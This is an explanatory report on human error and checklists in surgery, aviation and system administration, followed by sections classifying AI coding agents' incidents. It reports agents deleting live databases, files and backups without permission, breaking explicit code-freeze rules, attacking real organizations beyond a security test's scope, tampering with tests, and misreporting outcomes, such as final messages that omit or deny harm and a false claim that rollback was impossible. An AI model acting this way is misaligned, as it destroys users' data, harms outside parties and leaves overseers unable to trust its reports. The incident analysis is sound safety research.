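Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, so few clinicians get much practice handling them. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested whether written checklists would help. Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated crises, half randomly assigned to be handled with crisis checklists and half from memory. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without, according to Becker's ASC's *Study Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises*.

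The Hawthorne effect can't easily explain this difference, because the teams knew they were in a simulation both times. The benefit was also easier to detect than in the hospital studies because the researchers counted missed steps, which a checklist affects directly, rather than deaths, which have many other causes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many patients would have survived. Nurses and anesthesiologists were responsible for most of the steps, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* points out, so the result reveals less about surgeons.

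Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that teams working from memory took over 90 seconds to begin chest compressions on patients in ventricular fibrillation, when the heart stops pumping blood. With a checklist, teams completed all seven steps for treating malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anesthetics.

### How pilots use their checklists

Pilots sometimes perform a checklist without reading it. Degani and Wiener watched 42 airline crews on 72 flights. At night, some pilots took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it out of its slot, and recited the items from memory. To save time, some called out several items at once and got several answers back.

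Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, counted such departures from procedure. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights and recorded even the most minor ones. There were 194 in the use of checklists, or 3.2 per flight:

| What the pilots did | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Skipped the setup from memory and used a verification list as a do-list | 48 |
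| Answered without looking, answered before looking, or called a wrong setting correct | 43 |
| Left out an item, or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Went through the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Forgot to call for the checklist | 13 |

Only 28 of the 194 checklist errors (14%) were corrected. When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases, but only one of the 48 uses of a verification list as a do-list was corrected. Pilots probably notice a missing checklist because it leaves a gap in a familiar routine, whereas a badly performed one sounds much like a good one.

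Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. One airline's checklists had 197 items, so 3.2 deviations per flight would be about 1.6% of items, but pilots can deviate in several ways on each item, so the rate per opportunity is lower. Most deviations were harmless. The count of items that pilots answered without looking is rough, because Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads.

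A pilot who has just set a switch expects to find it set, and so may answer the checklist from memory, possibly of an earlier flight. Looking at the switch doesn't always help. A NASA researcher writing for Flight Safety Foundation reports that in eye-tracking studies, pilots sometimes looked at an instrument and saw what they expected to see. In these cases the checklist protects much less than a second check should, because the same expectation affects both the setup and the verification.

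Reading a checklist aloud doesn't make it easy to correct a superior. Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations of all kinds that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12.1% of those that captains made while flying. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often.

### Interruptions and design

A paper checklist doesn't show which items the crew has completed, so after an interruption the pilots have to remember where they stopped. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet because the wing tanks were empty, although the center tank held plenty of fuel. The crew should have switched on the center tank's pumps shortly after takeoff. But a knob had come off the autopilot and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first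 officer started it, paused to deal with the flaps and a radio call, and apparently missed the pumps. During the descent, the crew went through the emergency checklist and switched on all the pumps, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

Ticking off each item should reduce omissions. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate by Swain and Guttmann that nuclear plant operators make errors on 1% of checklist items when they have no way to tick them off and 0.3% when they do. If errors on different items were independent, operators would make at least one error on a 50-item list 39% of the time without ticks and 14% with them.

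The right length for a checklist is harder to decide. One airline required Boeing 757 pilots to check 50 items before takeoff, and another required 13. A longer list covers more dangers, but pilots in a hurry are more likely to rush it or skip parts. Degani and Wiener warn that checklists can become a "dumping site" for unrelated problems. For example, at one airline, two 757s landed with flight attendants still standing because the crews relied on an automatic sign to warn them. A government inspector then made pilots operate the sign by hand and added this step to the landing checklist, which gave them another task at one of the busiest points of the flight.

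Among their 16 guidelines, Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items near the start, before an interruption is likely, and ending with a call that the checklist is complete. They also want pilots to answer with the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", instead of "set" or "checked", which a pilot can say without looking.

Electronic checklists can track skipped items, and some can sense whether the crew has completed an item. Degani and Wiener describe a 1982 simulator study in which pilots made fewer errors with a computer-aided checklist than with a paper one, but took longer. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, caution that such systems may create new problems as well as solve old ones.

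### The Helios accident

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague. Maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure switch on manual. The pilots should have returned it to automatic, but they missed it when setting up the aircraft, during the checklist before starting the engines, and again during the checklist after takeoff.

As the aircraft climbed, a warning horn sounded because the cabin air was getting too thin. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the same horn also sounds when an aircraft is not properly set up for takeoff, and pilots hear it during tests before every flight. The crew seem to have mistaken it for the takeoff warning, and they kept climbing until they passed out. The autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

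The same pilots made all three checks, and they were used to finding the switch on automatic, so the checks were not independent. Three independent checks that each missed a wrong setting 1% of the time would all miss it once in a million flights. An emergency checklist for loss of cabin pressure could not help the pilots while they believed they had a different problem. Arriaga's simulated crises show how well people follow a crisis checklist, but a crew first has to work out which one it needs.

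Crews have missed critical settings in other accidents. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) looked at 27 major U.S. airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. Accident records like these don't show how many omissions checklists caught on flights that landed safely.

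### Runbooks and change checklists

Administrators use similar tools. A runbook lists the steps for a recurring job or a known kind of failure, such as rebuilding a standby database, and works like a do-list. A change checklist names conditions to confirm before altering a live system, such as having a recent backup and a way to reverse the change. In a pre-deployment review, a colleague examines a change before it goes live. A reviewer who sees only the author's description is in much the same position as a nurse who hears the dose before checking it.

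Amazon's 2017 outage shows the weakness of a do-list. A procedure can include the right command but still rely on the operator to type the inputs correctly, and in Amazon's case one input was wrong. A verification step just before the operator pressed Enter, like the prompt suggested earlier for Amazon's tool, would have given the operator a second chance to notice the error.

The volunteers who maintained the experimental auction service also had written instructions, and they still made 42 errors in 43 runs. Nobody did the same tasks without instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors the instructions prevented. Three novices forgot to add the new server's name to the list, so their servers never received any requests. A final item in the instructions to confirm that requests were arriving would probably have exposed the mistake.

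At GitLab, a checklist could have required the engineer to state the machine's name and role before deleting anything. Under Degani and Wiener's advice, the engineer would have had to answer "db1, primary" or "db2, standby" rather than "checked". An engineer who was sure the machine was db2 might still have answered from memory, as pilots do, so a tool that blocks deletion of the primary's data would be safer. Having software test every condition it can would also shorten the list that people have to read.

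None of these cases measures how many errors a runbook or change checklist prevents. The surgical trials can't provide that number either, because much of the benefit may have come from better-timed antibiotics and teamwork, and an administrator often works alone.

### What a checklist can't catch

The evidence that checklists help is strongest for lapses, such as the late antibiotics and the missed steps in a simulated crisis. Checklists can also catch slips and mode errors if they include the right condition and people actually check it. After hospitals introduced the WHO checklist, the share of operations in which staff confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud rose from 54% to 92%.

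A checklist rarely exposes a wrong plan. The pause before the incision confirms that the surgeon is about to perform the planned operation on the right patient, but not that the patient needs it. With a perfect checklist, the GitLab engineer would have deleted files on the right machine, but those files were not causing the problem.

Checklists are also likely to miss dangers that nobody has listed. According to *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*, studies have found that the WHO checklist reduces problems it targets, such as wound infections, but not blood clots in deep veins, which it doesn't target. In the internet-service study, a checklist would have helped the operator who wiped the last current copy of a database only if it had included an item to confirm that another copy was intact. That item is obvious in hindsight, but if administrators add one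 after every accident, the list will become too long for anyone to read carefully.

Open-ended items can help with both problems. Before the incision, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps and the anesthesia staff raise concerns specific to the patient, so someone can mention a danger that isn't on the list. Before running a deletion, an administrator could likewise tell a colleague why it is necessary, what it should remove and how long it should take. The colleague could then question the plan, and both would know what to expect if something went wrong.

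## Destructive actions by coding agents, classified as human errors

AI coding agents have deleted live databases, home folders and project histories during ordinary programming work. An investigator can classify an engineer's error by asking what the engineer intended. An agent will also give a fluent answer, but that answer may have little to do with what produced the command. The categories of human error are still somewhat useful for sorting these cases.

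### What the incident studies counted

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were problem reports on the software site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of software flaws. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the others demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness.

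The model's behavior contributed to 168 of the reports, the harness to 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. The table lists the main causes involving the model, excluding attacks. The last column, which is not part of the study, roughly translates these causes into human error categories. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Example | Nearest human category |
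|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files when asked to archive them | Usually a mistake |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleting all the project's code when asked to delete only files the agent had created | Mistake |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiping a whole drive because of badly placed quotation marks | Slip |
| Instruction ignored | 38 | Acknowledging a rule and then not following it | Lapse or violation |
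| Instruction lost | 28 | Losing a rule when the harness shortened a long session | Lapse |

Among reports that made clear whether the harm could be undone, the harm was permanent in 40%, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. In another 29%, the harm took substantial effort to repair.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Of these, 134 involved a destructive operation, meaning the agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorization. In 221, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Over 65% of the 547 incidents occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. These tasks require an agent to change things, which gives it more chances to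 do damage, but they may also be the tasks people request most often.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, took a wider view that included browser agents, payment agents and AI companies' own tests. They gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, checked them against the most detailed sources available, and kept 199. Each incident got a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision:

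- Wrong target (25 incidents). The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount.
- Goal overreach (27). The agent pursued its goal by leaving its scope, tampering with tests or escaping a restricted environment.
- Unchecked authority (27). The agent did roughly what someone had asked, but took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit.
- Instruction disregard (8). The agent broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on changes.

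Most of the other incidents involved outsiders who planted instructions or malicious software. Excluding those leaves 36 incidents with coding agents. The most common error among them, a wrong target, occurred in 21 and is the one most like GitLab's. Goal overreach accounts for only one of the 36, because 21 of its 27 cases come from AI companies' own tests.

The two studies seem to disagree about broken rules, which account for 40% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents and 4% of Wang's. Much of the gap probably arises because Al Hasan and Biswas gave an incident every label that fitted, while Wang gave it a single cause. Under Wang's rules, an agent that deletes the wrong database is labelled "wrong target" even if the task was unclear, and a broken rule could go unrecorded in the same way. Choosing a single cause also takes judgment. When another language model relabelled the 72 incidents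 that had harmed somebody outside a test, it chose the same cause for 55 of them.

### Why none of this gives a rate per command

These studies can't supply the *p* in the baseline formula, because they count failures but not the commands that went right. For example, 134 destructive incidents would be a very low failure rate over a billion commands but a very high one over 10,000. Al Hasan and Biswas say that their data cannot show how likely an agent is to fail at any given task.

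The count of failures isn't reliable either. Users are more likely to report a wiped database than a lost temporary file, and companies can deal with an incident privately. Popular tools with busy issue trackers also attract more reports. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong's 290 reports, but this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than a tool with ten reports.

Even the proportions depend on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 safety failures with no attacker. It found real harm in 24% of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI had acted. Removing the ten largest sources raised the figure to 40%. The paper compares its registry to the pilots' reporting system that Alexander used, which has the same limit.

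Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents as 108 offline simulations and ran five recent models in them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. These figures are rates per known hazard, because each session leads the agent to a hazard that has already caused an accident. Nobody knows how often agents meet such hazards in ordinary work.

### A framework for agents' errors

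Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted human-factors methods to agents. They look for causes in three places. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information, for example when an agent has access to more than its job requires. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, and there are four kinds:

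- Observation. The agent fails to detect an input or give it enough attention.
- Understanding. The agent misses what an input means for the task.
- Decision-making. The agent fails to weigh or choose properly among possible actions.
- Action execution. The agent carries out its chosen action wrongly.

Observation and understanding roughly match Endsley's levels of perception and comprehension. Errors in action execution resemble slips, and most mistakes begin in one of the other three categories.

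Ezell and colleagues warn that these labels describe visible flaws in an agent's output and behavior, and don't imply that the agent has a human-like mental state or really goes through four steps. The same caution applies to "mistake" and "violation". Saying that an agent mistook a live database for a test database means only that its commands and text fit that error. The label is useful if it helps people decide what to investigate and repair.

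In one case from Zhong's collection, an agent had to delete a file named "~". On Linux and similar systems, the command line treats "~" as the user's home folder unless the character is quoted or escaped. The agent did neither and deleted the home folder. If it had first displayed what "~" referred to, the problem would have been obvious.

This was a slip, an error in carrying out an action, because the agent had the right aim but wrote the wrong command. The main alternative is a mistake about how the command line treats the character, but that seems less likely because the rule is basic and a coding model will have seen it many times in training. Anyone with access to the model could test this by asking it, in a fresh session, what the command would delete. A correct answer would be evidence that the error was a slip.

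### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days having it build a user interface for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

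The agent could have checked which database its commands would reach. Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data, and the company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent could also have asked Lemkin, or investigated the empty query results that it later said had triggered the deletion. After the deletion, it told him that he could not roll the database back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Lemkin did recover his data.

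Violation is the most natural label, because the rule was explicit and Lemkin had repeated it many times. But breaking the freeze alone would not have destroyed anything. As with Reason's shunters, the harm also required an error, in this case about what the commands would affect.

Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident supports this. They set up a project under a code freeze in which running the software's tests wiped the live database. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions but in none of the 15 control sessions, which were under the same freeze. However, Replit's agent may have reached the database in some way other than running tests.

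The strongest alternative is to classify the error as a lapse, in which the freeze instruction had dropped out of a long conversation or no longer influenced the output. The agent's later statements are not a record of what happened inside the model. SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted disregarding a directive to show all proposed changes first, which seems to suggest a violation, but it also wrote that it had "panicked".

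### PocketOS, April 2026

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it encountered a mismatch in the login credentials, it deleted a storage volume at the company's infrastructure provider. The volume held the live database and its recent backups.

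PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single request and nine seconds. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS was down for 30 hours but recovered the data two days later.

Before the request, the agent could have checked which systems used the volume and where the backups were. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026) reports that the access token the agent used had been created for managing web domains but allowed any operation. A token for domains had no obvious connection to a login problem in staging, so it was another cue to stop and ask.

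This looks like a knowledge-based mistake because the agent met an unfamiliar problem and made a bad plan. Deleting stored data is a poor way to fix mismatched credentials, even in staging. The plan to wipe GitLab's standby database had the same flaw.

The case for calling this a violation is almost as strong. The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and when Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Both labels could be correct, because a mistaken plan can also break a rule. If the agent's earlier text had treated the volume as a disposable part of staging, the mistake would explain more, since the rule might not have seemed to apply. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot itself.

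### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes what happened after a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the model to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

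The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. It ran a command that compares two versions of the structure and can use a "shadow" database to do so. Prisma empties and rebuilds the shadow database, which therefore has to be disposable, but the agent supplied the address of the live database as the shadow database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. It rebuilt the database from outdated files, so two tables disappeared. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and reported what it had done. The developer recovered most of the data. The agent could have prevented the loss by comparing the two addresses or looking up what Prisma does to a shadow database.

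Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, which would be a mode error. But the account mentions no test database that the agent could have confused with it. It seems more likely that the text would have shown that the agent identified the database correctly but didn't understand what Prisma was about to do to it. That would be a knowledge-based mistake. A more distinctive name for the live database would help prevent a mode error, but not this mistake. A warning that Prisma was about to empty the database might help prevent both.

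### Windows links, September 2026

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent assigned to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of the work, but it also had to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as real folders, so its deletion followed them into the live files. It wrongly deleted about 48,000 files in less than two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

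Windows marks junctions in an ordinary directory listing, so the agent could have found them by listing the folder's contents first. It could also have counted the files it was about to delete. As with Amazon's servers, the number would probably have looked far too large for the job.

Clearing out a test environment before rebuilding it is usually sensible, so this was a rule-based mistake, in which the agent applied a good rule to a case where it didn't hold. In Ezell's framework, it was a failure of observation if the agent never displayed the listing, and a failure of understanding if the agent displayed it and went ahead anyway. The most plausible alternative is a slip, in which the agent meant to remove only the links but chose a command that also deleted what they pointed to.

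### What the logs could settle

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of an agent's prompts, tool results, reasoning text and actions, and to make them available to investigators. Public incident databases seldom contain these. For the five cases, such records might show the following:

| Case | Likeliest class | Strongest rival | Evidence that would favor the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
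| File named "~" | Slip | Mistake | A wrong statement, before the command, of what "~" refers to |
| Replit | Violation | Lapse | No mention of the freeze in the text the model received |
| PocketOS | Knowledge-based mistake | Violation | Text before the request that cites the rule and overrides it |
| Shadow database | Knowledge-based mistake | Mode error | Text that calls the live address a test database |
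| Windows links | Rule-based mistake | Slip | A plan to remove only the links |

### Reading intention from text

An agent's plan and its command are both text from the same model, so the closest thing to a slip is a command that contradicts the plan the agent stated before it. If the agent stated no plan, or only a vague one such as "clean up the test folder", there is no way to tell a slip from a mistake.

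A clear plan in a model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the model's action. Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence still. PocketOS's agent wrote "I decided to do it on my own" in answer to a question, after the outcome was known. Wang and colleagues don't count agents' own accounts as evidence. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with one model, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

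Investigators do have one advantage with agents, which is that they can put a model back in the same situation. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and cut each one off just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step five times, and then repeated this with one thing changed. Some of the results bear directly on the classification:

- In 14 sessions the harm was a rare slip. The model repeated it in fewer than three of the five attempts, and in none of three more.
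- In 63 sessions, harm fell by at least half when the researchers removed the task's request for the step or the pressure in the task.
- In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard had this effect whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had missed the hazard.
- In 42 sessions the model kept choosing the harmful step, and none of the changes halved the harm, even a warning immediately beforehand.

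Most of these harmful steps were therefore stable responses to the situation, which is more typical of mistakes than of slips. But the sessions probably came from incidents that each model had already repeated often, so they were unlikely to include rare slips. Slips can also be stable. The B-17 pilots kept making the same slip because the cockpit's design made it easy, and a model that left out the same quotation marks every time would appear to be making a mistake.

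### When an agent ignores a rule

When a session becomes too long for the model, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary that leaves out a rule. This is more like a handover in which nobody passes on the instruction than a lapse, because the model can't be said to have forgotten a rule that is missing from its input. The anesthesiologist who took over a patient without knowing that the tubing held adrenaline was in a similar position. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this problem.

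Incidents in which an agent loses track of earlier instructions or facts may be becoming less common. Al Hasan and Biswas found that these incidents peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that models with room for longer sessions may explain the decline, but they can't confirm this because the reports seldom identify the model version.

Cases in which the rule is still in the input are harder to classify. One user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. This could be a lapse, if the rule had too little influence when the agent generated the change, or a violation, if the agent put finishing the task ahead of the rule.

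Agents' explanations after an incident can suggest either a lapse or a violation. An agent in Zhong's collection wrote that it gets focused on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules", which sounds like a lapse. The PocketOS agent's explanation sounds like a violation. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of their incidents to "instruction prioritization failure", a label that covers both. They stress that when they call an agent's output deceptive, they mean a pattern in the text, not an intention.

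A reminder can prevent a lapse but does little about a deliberate violation. This suggests a test for agents that doesn't depend on their intentions, which is to repeat the rule and see whether the behavior changes. When Wang and colleagues did this in the user's message, harm fell by at least half in 32 of the 208 sessions. Those cases behave like lapses. (The figure is not a share of all rule-breaking, because not every session had a rule to repeat.)

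If repeating the rule makes no difference, the case looks more like a violation, in which something in the task or the model's training outweighs the rule. It could also be a mistake about what the rule covers. For example, an agent that runs the tests during a code freeze may not have considered testing a change.

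## Where agents fail as people do and where they do not

The categories of human error fit many agent incidents, but that doesn't show that agents err for the same reasons as people. If the reasons are the same, decades of research on human operators should predict where agents will go wrong, but if they differ, agents will also make errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for.

### The case for human-like errors

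Language models learn from text that people wrote, including commands, manuals and bug reports, so they probably pick up people's shortcuts along with their skills. If engineers seldom list a test folder's contents before deleting it, a model may seldom do so either. Agents also work on the same systems as people, with the same look-alike names and no message after a successful deletion.

Ezell and colleagues start from a cautious version of this view. They follow the aviation industry's scheme for classifying accidents, which traces an unsafe act back through the working conditions, the supervision and the organization. One of their examples is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. An engineer missing the same messages would probably fail too, whether or not the two think alike.

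Agents, like people, confuse things that look alike. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. Hospitals similarly confused newborns with names like Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson.

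Agents also press on with a plan. Anthropic replayed another of the incidents, involving Claude Mythos 5, from points close to a harmful step, and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 55% when it took one step in between, and 40% when it took three. This looks like the plan continuation of the crew at Little Rock, who kept going as the weather worsened. The mechanism may be different, though, because pilots have less attention to spare as an approach gets busier, while the whole message was still in the model's input at every step.

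Agents also often forget things, as people do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures. In long tasks, agents lost track of the original goal, reread files and repeated commands that had already failed, much like someone who has lost their place after an interruption. Many of the papers tested older models, so current agents may do this less.

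### The case for alien errors

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) begins with the safeguards societies have built around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. These safeguards work because people make mistakes in familiar ways. For example, someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often admit that they don't know the answer to a calculus question.

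According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's errors come at seemingly random times, are spread more evenly across topics than a person's, and give no sign of ignorance. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. People occasionally make errors this strange, but Schneier and Sanders point out that we tend not to put such people in charge of decisions, and they would restrict AI systems in the same way. If they are right about these errors, a supervisor can't safely review only the difficult commands.

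Current agents' errors seem to depend at least partly on how hard a task is for people. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, timed human experts on the tasks it gave to models. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models in early 2025 completed nearly all the tasks that took people under four minutes and less than 10% of those that took over four hours. Newer models can handle much longer tasks.

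Errors also cluster by project. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns, points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. After a session with a breakdown, the next session on the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some of this difference may arise because some developers complain more than others. Neither result rules out a rare, bizarre error on an easy task, since an agent that wiped the wrong disk once in 10,000 simple jobs would still have an almost perfect average success rate.

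Shared errors are better evidence for the alien view. The attack on the wrong company happened in four separate runs of the same test, with the same target each time. Four administrators might also be misled by a shared name, but they would have different memories and habits, while copies of a model all come from the same training.

Shared weaknesses can make harm arrive all at once, even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100 administrators each have a 1% chance of falling for a misleading name. On average, one of them will. If 100 copies of a model have the same error rate but share all their weaknesses, then on average no copy will make the error on 99 out of 100 misleading names, and every copy will make it on the other one.

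Real copies of a model don't behave that uniformly. In another of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realized that its surroundings were real. When researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe or that it always fails.

### Stating a danger and acting on it

An agent can describe a danger correctly and still cause it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on the same 328 risky scenarios in three ways:

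- Knowledge. The model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files without checking their importance when a disk was nearly full, and answered whether this was risky. Every model recognized more than 98% of the risks.
- Identification. The model read the detailed record of an agent's commands and their results, and answered the same question. The models recognized between 60% and 88% of the risks.
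- Execution. The model took over just before the risky step and chose what to do next. The models acted safely in only 5% to 26% of scenarios.

The true gap is probably smaller. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The researchers chose the scenarios because agents had already gone wrong in them, and they counted an action as safe only if it got the top score on a four-point scale. The models were also from 2023 to early 2025. Still, adding safety instructions raised the share of safe actions from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 and from 16% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1. Those models must have had relevant knowledge that they didn't use without the added instructions.

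Much newer models show a similar gap. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at their own organization, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

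Järviniemi's team took a summary of the model's work from just before a harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools. When asked, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary had about four additions. When allowed to continue with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in every sample. Only adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack made much difference, and the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

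Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so a model that attacked had not necessarily written beforehand that the attack would hurt someone. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack.

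The result also depends on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the seven, may have done better partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often.

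People also act against what they know. The railway shunters who stood between moving wagons knew it was dangerous, but breaking the rule saved them trouble. GitLab's engineer would have agreed that nobody should delete the primary database, but didn't know that was the one being deleted. An administrator who knew that a command would harm a stranger, and gained nothing by running it, would presumably stop, though the experiment had no human participants to confirm this.

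### What happens inside the model

A model could state a danger but fail to act on it for at least two reasons. The information about the danger could be lost by the time the model chooses an action, or it could still be present but have little influence on the choice. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on three fairly small models whose internal activity researchers can inspect and alter.

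Each scenario included an action that was possible but against the stated policy. The model either judged the action, answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or chose between it and some alternatives. The researchers measured its preference for the forbidden action *a* as

$$m = \ell(a) - \log \sum_{b} e^{\ell(b)}$$

Here *ℓ* is the length-adjusted log-probability the model assigns to the text of an action, and *b* stands for each alternative in turn. A lower *m* means a weaker preference for the forbidden action.

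The models' internal activity still carried information about safety when they chose an action. The team trained a simple detector to predict from the model's internal activity during judgment whether an action was safe. The detector also worked on the activity during choice, with best scores between 0.76 and 0.88 across the three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team then altered the internal activity directly. Pushing it toward BLOCK reliably changed the model's judgment, but it shifted the preference for the forbidden action only 1% to 4% as much as an equally strong push in a direction derived from the choice itself. In these models, recognizing a danger and avoiding it seem to depend on largely separate processes.

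A model's written verdict may affect its later choice more than the internal activity behind it. In one of the three models, changing the internal activity strongly shifted the later choice if it also flipped the written verdict between ALLOW and BLOCK, but had almost no effect if the verdict stayed the same. Far larger models may work differently, but this is a plausible mechanism for the gap that Järviniemi's team observed.

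### Explaining away the evidence

In the incident that Anthropic considers most serious, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The researchers later showed each result from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified a result as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated the result as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address the question.

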